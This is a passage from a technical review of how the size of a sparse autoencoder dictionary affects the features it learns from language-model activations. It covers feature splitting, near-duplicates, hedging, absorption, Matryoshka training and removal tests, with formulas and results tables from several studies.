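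Language-model activations are unlikely to lie on so few rays, so the limit for them is probably close to the number of data points. Real dictionaries are far below this limit. The largest ones that Zhang and Wang trained themselves had 65,536 features and used 73.7 million training tokens, or over 1,100 tokens per feature. An ordinary encoder also limits splitting. It switches a feature on for every input on one side of a flat boundary, so it cannot give a separate feature to a single data point that lies in the middle of others. The theorem describes which way the objective pushes as dictionaries grow, but it doesn't predict how far the features of any particular dictionary will split.

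### Where the count levelled off

The growth did stop in a small experiment. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) trained networks with 64 hidden neurons on three parity tasks, which require determining whether the number of ones among four bits is odd or even. They then trained dictionaries on the hidden activations, with sizes from half to 16 times the number of neurons (32 to 1,024 features). Because the tasks are simple, the number of meaningful features should be limited.

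With a penalty weight of 0.1 or more, the feature count levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a weight of 0.01, it kept rising over the whole range, a rise that Bereska and colleagues attribute to feature splitting. A weight of 10 suppressed the features entirely.

The count in this experiment is an effective number, not a tally of active features. If pⱼ is the share of all activation that belongs to feature j, the effective number is

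$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_{j=1}^{m}p_j\ln p_j\Big).$$

Ten equally used features give F = 10, and rare or weak features add little to F. If a feature with a 1% share splits into two equal halves, F rises by only 0.7%. A flat curve therefore rules out widespread splitting of the heavily used features, but rare features could still be splitting.

This result conflicts less with Dorrell's than it may seem. When λ is larger, the stopping rule can be met with fewer directions, so a small λ leaves more room for growth. The models also differ, because Bereska and colleagues' encoder must use the same directions as the decoder. Neither result implies that the plateau equals the number of factors. Bereska and colleagues warn that absolute counts change with the sparse autoencoder's settings, and recommend comparing only networks analysed in the same way.

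No plateau appeared in a study of steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, took differences between activations on unsafe and safe responses and trained small dictionaries on them, always with four features active on average. Language models acting as judges then removed directions that were irrelevant, had effects that didn't match their descriptions, or repeated another direction. For one layer of the model Qwen2.5-7B, they also did this with singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard method that finds perpendicular directions of greatest variation:

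| Size | Directions kept, sparse autoencoder | Consistency of effect | Directions kept, SVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 | 0.44 | 7 |
| 32 | 8 | 0.48 | 8 |
| 64 | 18 | 0.54 | 7 |
| 128 | 33 | 0.56 | 11 |

The consistency column measures how similar a direction's effects are across different prompts. Larger dictionaries gave more directions, each with a somewhat more consistent effect. With 16 features, one direction covered cyberattacks in general, while with 64, separate directions covered malware, unauthorised access, software vulnerabilities and denial-of-service attacks. SVD gave the judges twice as many candidates at each size (every direction and its opposite), but the number they kept hardly grew, so having more candidates was not enough by itself.

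From size 32 onwards, about a quarter of the directions were kept, so most of the added ones were still redundant or unusable. The largest size tested was 128, so it is unclear whether the number kept would stop growing at larger sizes. Hiramatsu and colleagues treat the size as a setting that determines how fine-grained the concepts are, and used 16 in their main experiments largely because every extra direction adds to the judging work.

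### Near-duplicate directions

Extra features can also repeat a direction already in the dictionary. Zhang and Wang looked for such repeats in over 600 dictionaries, counting two features as near-duplicates if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Bussmann and Leask used the same threshold to compare different dictionaries, so features produced by the same split can also count as near-duplicates. As a check, Zhang and Wang compared written explanations of the features, which tended to be more similar when the features' directions were more similar.

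A feature's dominance is the average share of a token's total activation that the feature supplies. Near-duplicates were most common among the dominant features. In the median dictionary, features in the top quarter by dominance had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active feature.

For three combinations of dictionary type and language model, the benchmark lists results at three sizes. The table gives the share of features in the top quarter that had a near-duplicate within that quarter:

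| Dictionary type and language model | 4,096 features | 16,384 features | 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, TinyStories | 21.2% | 16.7% | 28.6% |
| Standard, GPT-2 small | 5.0% | 5.0% | 10.3% |
| Gated, TinyStories | 4.2% | 4.1% | 9.0% |

(The TinyStories model has a single layer and was trained on simple stories. A gated dictionary decides separately which features are active and how strong they are.)

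In all three rows, the largest dictionary has the most duplication, but going from 4,096 to 16,384 features didn't increase it. These combinations also come from a list of the ten worst cases. Across all dictionaries, the average share for the top quarter varied by type from 0.2% to 3.8%. The data therefore don't show a general effect of size.

Total counts of near-duplicate pairs are even harder to interpret. For JumpReLU dictionaries, which ignore activations below a learned threshold, the count on GPT-2 small rose from 430,005 at the smallest size to about 1.02 million at the middle size, then fell to 346,169 at the largest. On average, about half of the pairs in JumpReLU dictionaries included a feature that never fired in the sample. Such features can keep similar directions from the start of training, so they are unused capacity rather than repeated information.

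Training doesn't remove all the duplicates that are in use, because they may not increase the training loss. Suppose two features have the same direction but fire on different inputs. Each input activates one feature, just as it would if a single feature covered both cases. Zhang and Wang call this pattern sharding. In a dictionary with 65,536 features for the model Pythia-160M, one feature fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose", with a similarity of 0.74 between their directions. In a sample, they fired 316 and 57 times respectively, but only 7 times together. Adding either direction to the activations raised the model's score for the same next word by a similar amount.

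Near-duplicate directions are therefore not necessarily redundant in the information-theoretic sense. Suppose that a concept y is present in half of all inputs, and that two shards, a and b, each fire on half of those cases and never together. Each shard alone gives 0.311 bits about y, but the two together give the full bit, so the interaction information is

$$J=1-0.311-0.311\approx+0.38\text{ bits}.$$

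Synergy outweighs redundancy because when one shard is silent, an observer still has to check the other. If a and b fired on exactly the same inputs, each would give 1 bit and J would be −1, as for the two copies of colour in code B. The directions are the same in both cases, so researchers have to look at when the features fire to tell split features from duplicates. In Zhang and Wang's analysis of near-duplicate pairs, 21.5% of the pairs fired at largely separate positions. In another 15.3%, one feature fired mostly where the other did.

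### Whether the same features return

If features were canonical, a second training run on the same data should find them again. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite earlier work in which two standard dictionaries trained from different random starting points shared as few as 30% of their features. They argue that much higher agreement is possible and that researchers should routinely report the level of agreement.

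Their score, PW-MCC, is the MCC between two dictionaries, with the cosine similarity of their directions w and w′ in place of correlation:

$$\text{PW-MCC}=\frac1m\max_{\pi}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{|w_j\cdot w'_{\pi(j)}|}{\|w_j\|\,\|w'_{\pi(j)}\|}.$$

On language-model activations, TopK dictionaries reached an agreement of about 0.80. A TopK dictionary keeps only the k strongest features for each input, so it has no sparsity penalty to tune. Dictionaries with higher agreement also had features with more similar written explanations. Agreement depended on how often a feature fired.

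Song and colleagues explain the advantage of TopK with an identifiability theorem. Suppose that every input uses at most k directions, that the reconstruction is perfect, and that no two codes with at most k active features produce the same output. With suitable data, any two dictionaries that meet these conditions are then the same up to reordering and rescaling, even if they are overcomplete. The theorem uses

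$$n=k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

data points, which is 940,800 for m = 16 and k = 3, and astronomically many for the dictionaries of language models. It shows that being overcomplete doesn't by itself prevent agreement, but it can't guarantee agreement in practice.

One test of the idea used artificial data with 16 true directions in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. Given 50,000 data points and the right m and k, TopK dictionaries matched the true directions with a score of 0.97, and standard ones with 0.63. The standard dictionaries' score is close to chance, because in only 8 dimensions two sets of 16 random directions already score roughly 0.6 when the pairing picks the best matches. In a language model with 768 dimensions, random dictionaries of 16,384 directions would score only about 0.15, so a score of 0.80 is strong evidence that much of the dictionary recurs.

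An average of 0.80 could mean that every feature returned slightly changed, or that most returned exactly while others had no counterpart. The artificial test also used the true number of directions as the dictionary size, but nobody knows that number for a language model. When Hiramatsu and colleagues repeated their main experiment on the same layer with another random seed, the judges kept five directions instead of seven. Hacking, explosives, trafficking, misinformation and refusals appeared both times, but the boundaries between concepts changed.

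Agreement between runs also doesn't show that the features are the right units. If two dictionaries trained on the same data each had one direction per data point, they would agree perfectly, but neither would represent any general concept.

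## Features that mix, absorb or fire together at different dictionary sizes

Features in the same dictionary can depend on one another in ways that change with the dictionary's size. When there are too few features, one of them may mix two correlated concepts, which researchers call hedging. When there are enough features for both concepts, the feature for the more general one may not activate on cases that a more specific feature covers. This is called absorption.

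### Small dictionaries mix correlated concepts

Suppose that activation vectors contain two concepts with perpendicular directions f₁ and f₂ of length 1. Concept 1 occurs in half of all inputs. Concept 2 occurs in a fifth of them, and only alongside concept 1. A dictionary with one direction w of length 1 and no offset reconstructs x as (w·x)w, and its average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2-w^{\mathsf T}Mw,\qquad M=\mathbb{E}[xx^{\mathsf T}]=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.2\\0.2&0.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

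The first term is 0.7 for every w. The second reaches its maximum of 0.6 when w points along 2f₁ + f₂, so the best direction mixes the concepts two to one and has an error of 0.1. The pure direction f₁ reconstructs concept 1 perfectly when it occurs alone, but has an error of 0.2 because it misses concept 2 completely. The mixture makes a small error on every input that contains concept 1.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found the same effect in trained sparse autoencoders with a single feature. In their data, concept 1 occurred in a quarter of inputs, and concept 2 occurred in a fifth of the inputs that contained concept 1. The feature's similarity to concept 2 was about a quarter of its similarity to concept 1, close to the 0.24 that the calculation above gives for these frequencies. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't prevent the mixing, because the mixed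 feature fires no more often than a feature for concept 1 alone would.

Other relations between the concepts gave different results. When the concepts were independent, the feature represented only concept 1, but the learned offset included concept 2 at a strength of 0.2, equal to how often concept 2 occurred. When the concepts were positively correlated but each could occur alone, the feature mixed them only when the penalty was weak. When they were negatively correlated, the feature included a negative amount of concept 2, whatever the penalty. Adding a second feature removed the mixing in both correlated cases.

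To measure hedging in language models, where the concepts are unknown, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to a trained dictionary and continued training it. They measured how far the old directions had moved along the new ones, compared with a copy trained equally long without additions, and subtracted the movement expected along 64 random directions. In one dictionary for Google's Gemma-2-2B model, a newly added feature responded to stylesheets in web pages. The old feature that lost the most along the new feature's direction responded to "rel", an attribute that links stylesheets and other files to a page.

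Across dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 features, hedging was far higher in the small ones, especially at 4,096 features and below, and it never reached zero, even in the largest. Part of the decline may come from the measure itself, because the score is an average over all the old features, and adding 64 new features enlarges the smallest dictionary by half but the largest by only 0.1%. If each new feature disturbed the same number of old ones at every size, the average would still be 512 times lower in the largest dictionary than in the smallest.

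### Large dictionaries leave gaps in general features

Absorption reduces total activation in the same way as the merged feature for letters in base64. Let f₁ now stand for "starts with S" and f₂ for the word "short", again perpendicular and of length 1. A single feature along f₁ + f₂ needs a strength of 1.41, instead of a total of 2 for the separate features. The dictionary still needs f₁ for other words that start with S. Total activation is therefore lowest when the dictionary keeps the general feature, merges its direction into the feature for "short", and leaves the general feature inactive on that word.

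Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, proved that training can reach this solution gradually. Let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The specific feature has the direction f₂ + δf₁, and the encoder of the general feature responds to f₁ − δf₂. On "short", the general feature then has a strength of 1 − δ and the specific one a strength of 1. The reconstruction is exact for every δ, and the total strength is 2 − δ. If all directions must have length 1, the total becomes

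$$1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2},$$

which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41. Every small step towards absorption therefore lowers the penalty in either version.

One real example comes from a dictionary of about 16,000 features for Gemma-2-2B. One feature fired on most words starting with S but not on "short", where a feature for that word fired instead. The "short" feature's direction had a similarity of only 0.12 to the S direction found by a probe, a linear classifier trained on the activations. This was about a fifth of the general feature's similarity, but the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the S direction. When the researchers removed the S part from the "short" feature's direction, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling answer.

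To measure how common absorption is, they trained a probe for each first letter and found the features that best detected the same letter. They then looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which none of those features activated. They counted a token as absorbed if a different feature, partly aligned with the probe, affected the model's answer much more than any other feature did. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classified correctly.

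Every dictionary tested showed absorption, and the rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token. The measure covers only spelling, and it probably underestimates absorption because it leaves out general features that fire weakly rather than not at all. In artificial data where the strength of the general concept varied slightly, the general feature typically fired at 0.22 instead of 1 when the specific concept was also present. If the specific concept occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general feature fired at 0.67.

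### Controlled tests from 2026

Artificial concepts let researchers check which solution training actually reaches. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for a different outcome, in which features for apple, banana and pear collapse into one direction for fruit. In their model, each specific concept is the shared direction plus its own perpendicular part of length α. If k fruits occur together and each active feature costs λ, separate features cost λk and leave no error. The shared direction costs only λ but leaves an error of α²k, so it is cheaper when

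$$\lambda\ge\frac{\alpha^2k}{k-1}.$$

For α = 1, the threshold is 2 with two fruits and approaches 1 with many. With a single fruit, the shared direction never lowers the loss. The formula depends on the penalty on activity and on how many related concepts occur together, but not on the size of the dictionary.

The predicted threshold was within 15% of the observed one in all 30 artificial settings. This is a weak test because it compared the losses of the same two solutions on sampled data. Trained TopK dictionaries switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. The other four settings all had 16 concepts per family, and their dictionaries kept a shared direction alongside specific ones. In dictionaries for Pythia-160M, the predicted ordering of word families also held for families that the researchers had not used to design the test. However, they had replaced their preregistered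 test because the size of the word families dominated its results.

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 dictionaries on 256 known concepts in 64 dimensions, where some concepts occurred only alongside others. None recovered all the concepts, and none contained a feature that merged exactly two of them. These are the results when half of the possible pairs were nested in this way:

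| Dictionary size | Penalty weight | Concepts matched | Median similarity to the closest feature | Active features per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.0001 | 0.0% | 0.47 | 80 |
| 256 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.57 | 78 |
| 256 | 0.003 | 0.5% | 0.73 | 115 |
| 256 | 0.01 | 0.0% | 0.58 | 122 |
| 512 | 0.001 | 3.6% | 0.71 | 120 |

(A concept is matched if it has its own feature with a similarity of at least 0.95.)

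Plascencia describes size as the strongest influence, which is true of the share of matched concepts, but tripling the penalty from 0.001 to 0.003 raised the median similarity slightly more than doubling the size did. The reconstructions were almost perfect in every case, yet the dictionaries used 78 to 122 features for inputs that contained about six concepts. Under these conditions, training didn't reach the sparse solutions where features should merge in theory. Another 3,300 runs with ordinary minibatch training, covering more nesting fractions and a third dictionary size, also produced no full recovery or merging.

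### Features that fire together

Features that fire on the same tokens can form clusters. Clarke, in *SAE Latent Co-occurrence*, reports that these clusters map out interpretable subspaces, in which features combine to express a meaning or help resolve an ambiguity. Most of the features can still be interpreted separately. The clusters become smaller and rarer as the dictionary grows, so Clarke suggests they are typical of small dictionaries with coarse features. This fits with feature splitting, since a larger dictionary can use one feature to represent a meaning that a smaller one represents with a combination.

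Unrelated features also fire together by chance less often in larger dictionaries. If 50 of 1,000 features are active per token, each fires on 5% of tokens on average, and two unrelated features fire together on 0.25%. With 50 of 10,000 active, the figure is 0.0025%. A comparison between sizes therefore has to measure how much more often features fire together than they would by chance.

Features that rarely fire together can still depend on each other. After full absorption, the "starts with S" feature is silent whenever the "short" feature fires, so the two never fire on the same token. Joint firing could therefore fall as absorption increases.

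### Removing a concept

Removing features shows whether a dictionary keeps one concept separate from others. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, compared over 200 dictionaries of seven designs, with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features. Three of their tests measure disentanglement through interventions:

- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a classifier trained on data in which two properties coincide, such as profession and gender. The test sets the features most relevant to gender to zero and measures how much better the classifier then recognises profession.
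- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** uses a separate classifier for each of several classes. Removing the features most relevant to one class should make its own classifier less accurate and leave the others unaffected.
- **RAVEL** swaps feature values between tokens to change one attribute. For example, the model should place Paris in Japan but still associate it with the French language.

Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better, and language models could describe their features more accurately. But in most designs, SCR worsened as the dictionary grew. This happened even when the researchers varied the number of features removed, which suggests that the decline was not just due to removing a smaller share of a larger dictionary. They suspect that splitting and absorption spread a concept over too many features.

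All the dictionaries received the same amount of training data, which may have put the larger ones at a disadvantage. SCR and TPP each use only two datasets, according to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). The better descriptions also don't prove that the features are better. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that dictionaries whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

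In some cases, however, larger dictionaries make removal more selective. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, taught four language models facts about invented authors and then tried to make them forget one author at a time. They weakened the 50 to 500 features that fired more strongly on that author than on the others. Selectivity is the resulting increase in the model's prediction loss on the target author, divided by the increase on the authors it should remember. Overlap is the share of features active on either group that are active on both:

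| Language model | Selectivity, 4K features | Selectivity, 16K | Selectivity, 64K | Overlap, 4K | Overlap, 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.34 | 2.17 | 2.03 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.55 | 2.62 | 3.48 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.08 | 4.32 | 5.52 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.08 | 4.35 | 6.06 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The two largest language models benefited clearly from larger dictionaries, and the smallest did not. Hatua and colleagues attribute the benefit to better separation of the features. Separation can't be the whole explanation, because overlap fell almost equally in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, while selectivity rose far more in GPT-2 Large. Selectivity is also a ratio, so a high value doesn't show that the model forgot much.

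The conflict with SAEBench may arise because the two studies removed different kinds of concepts. A larger dictionary is more likely to have features that suit narrow concepts, such as facts about one author, but it may divide a broad concept such as gender among many specific features. Neither study tested broad and narrow concepts under the same conditions.

Even when each feature seems to represent one concept, changing it can affect others. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained several types of dictionary on the activations. DCI disentanglement was high but completeness was low, and a simple classifier generally needed about ten features to reach its peak accuracy on a concept. The high disentanglement may be partly due to the number of features, because having more features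 also raised this score for the linear mixtures that Joshi and colleagues built by hand.

The researchers then strengthened the feature most correlated with each concept and measured the effect on all the concepts. They divided the intended effect by the sum of the effects on other concepts. The average ratio was between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the design, the language model and the correlations in the training data, so the side effects together were usually larger than the intended effect. Some individual features did much better, with ratios above 1.

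### Training several sizes at once

A Matryoshka dictionary, named after the nested Russian dolls, contains several dictionaries of increasing size. The smallest might consist of the first 128 features, the next of the first 512, and so on. Each must reconstruct the input without the features that come after it. As *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains, the designer can fix the sizes in advance or draw them at random for each batch. If x̂⁽ˢ⁾ is the reconstruction from the s-th dictionary and P⁽ˢ⁾ its sparsity penalty, training minimises the average of

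$$\sum_s \beta_s\left(\|x-\hat{x}^{(s)}\|^2+\lambda P^{(s)}\right),$$

where all the weights βₛ are 1 in the standard version.

The two-concept example shows why nested training discourages absorption but encourages hedging. Suppose the smallest dictionary has one feature. If that feature represents concept 1 alone, the average squared error is 0.2. If absorption stops the feature from firing whenever concept 2 is present, the dictionary reconstructs nothing on a fifth of inputs. The squared error on those inputs is 2, so the average rises to 0.4. If the feature instead mixes concepts 1 and 2 in a two-to-one ratio, the average is 0.1.

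In SAEBench, Matryoshka dictionaries reconstructed activations slightly less well than the best other designs but did better on absorption and all three removal tests at the usual levels of sparsity. As they grew, their SCR generally improved and absorption increased only slightly. They often lost their advantage when more than 200 features were active per token, and they had no SCR advantage in the smaller Pythia-160M model. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting also doesn't ensure that the same features reappear in another training run or at another level of sparsity.

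Chanin and colleagues tried to balance hedging and absorption by giving the smaller dictionaries less weight. Hedging adds some of the specific concept to the general feature's encoder, while absorption subtracts some, so the two can cancel out. With one general concept and three equally common specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary gave an almost perfect result. When the specific concepts had different frequencies, no single weight balanced the two effects for all three.

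They also trained Matryoshka dictionaries of 32,768 features with five nested sizes on Gemma-2-2B, using ten random seeds per setting. Giving each dictionary about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, so that the smallest had a weight of 0.32, produced better results on TPP, feature splitting and concept detection than equal weights or no nesting. SCR is meant to measure much the same thing as TPP, but it was better with larger weights on the smaller dictionaries, and the researchers could not fully explain the difference.

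### Separating size from sparsity

Adding features to a dictionary and letting more of them fire on each token have different effects, and sometimes opposite ones. Karvonen and colleagues varied both, as did the studies of hedging and absorption:

| Measure | More features in the dictionary | More active features per token |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Falls sharply | Changes little, but is higher in some designs when very few are active |
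| Absorption | Rises in most designs | Falls |
| Reconstruction | Improves | Improves |
| Accuracy of descriptions | Improves | Often falls |
| SCR | Falls in most designs | Best at moderate numbers |

A researcher could therefore reduce absorption in a large dictionary by allowing more features to fire on each token, but the features may then be harder to describe. In the first-letter tests, features from dictionaries with many active features per token missed fewer cases but made more false detections than those from dictionaries with few. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, reproduced this trade-off on artificial data, where they knew exactly when each concept was present. Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50 to 150 active features as a compromise, although TPP and RAVEL scores were best above 400.

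Keeping the penalty weight constant doesn't keep sparsity constant. In Plascencia's experiment, doubling the dictionary size at the same penalty raised the number of active features from 78 to 120. Hatua and colleagues also used the same penalty settings at every size, so changes in sparsity may explain some of the gain in selectivity. SAEBench partly avoids this problem by averaging over dictionaries with 40 to 200 active features per token, but the mix of sparsity levels within that range still varied between designs.

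### Synergy between dictionary features

Absorption can turn redundancy into synergy. Take the frequencies from the hedging example, where a general concept y occurs in half of inputs and a specific one in a fifth, always alongside y. Let a be the general feature and b the specific one, and consider only whether each is on or off. Without absorption, a gives the full bit about y, and b repeats 0.24 bits of it. With full absorption, a fires on only 30% of inputs and gives 0.40 bits, while both features together still give the full bit. The interaction information is

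$$J_{\text{before}}=1-1-0.24=-0.24,\qquad J_{\text{after}}=1-0.396-0.237\approx+0.37.$$

Absorption tends to rise with dictionary size, so larger dictionaries could have more synergy about general concepts. Pinchaud found the opposite trend in Boltzmann machines, whose training doesn't reward sparsity in this way.

No one appears to have published a measurement of synergy between dictionary features at different sizes. The closest evidence comes from Mueller and colleagues, who strengthened two features at once and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. The sum explained 98% to 100% of the variance in the combined effect, so the features hardly interacted. This tests how features affect the model's later activations, whereas synergy concerns what an observer can learn from the features. Two features can have perfectly additive effects and still both be needed to tell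 whether a general concept is present, as a and b are after absorption. Claflin proposes in *Feature Integration Spaces* that networks encode features separately from how those features combine, and trains models to capture both.
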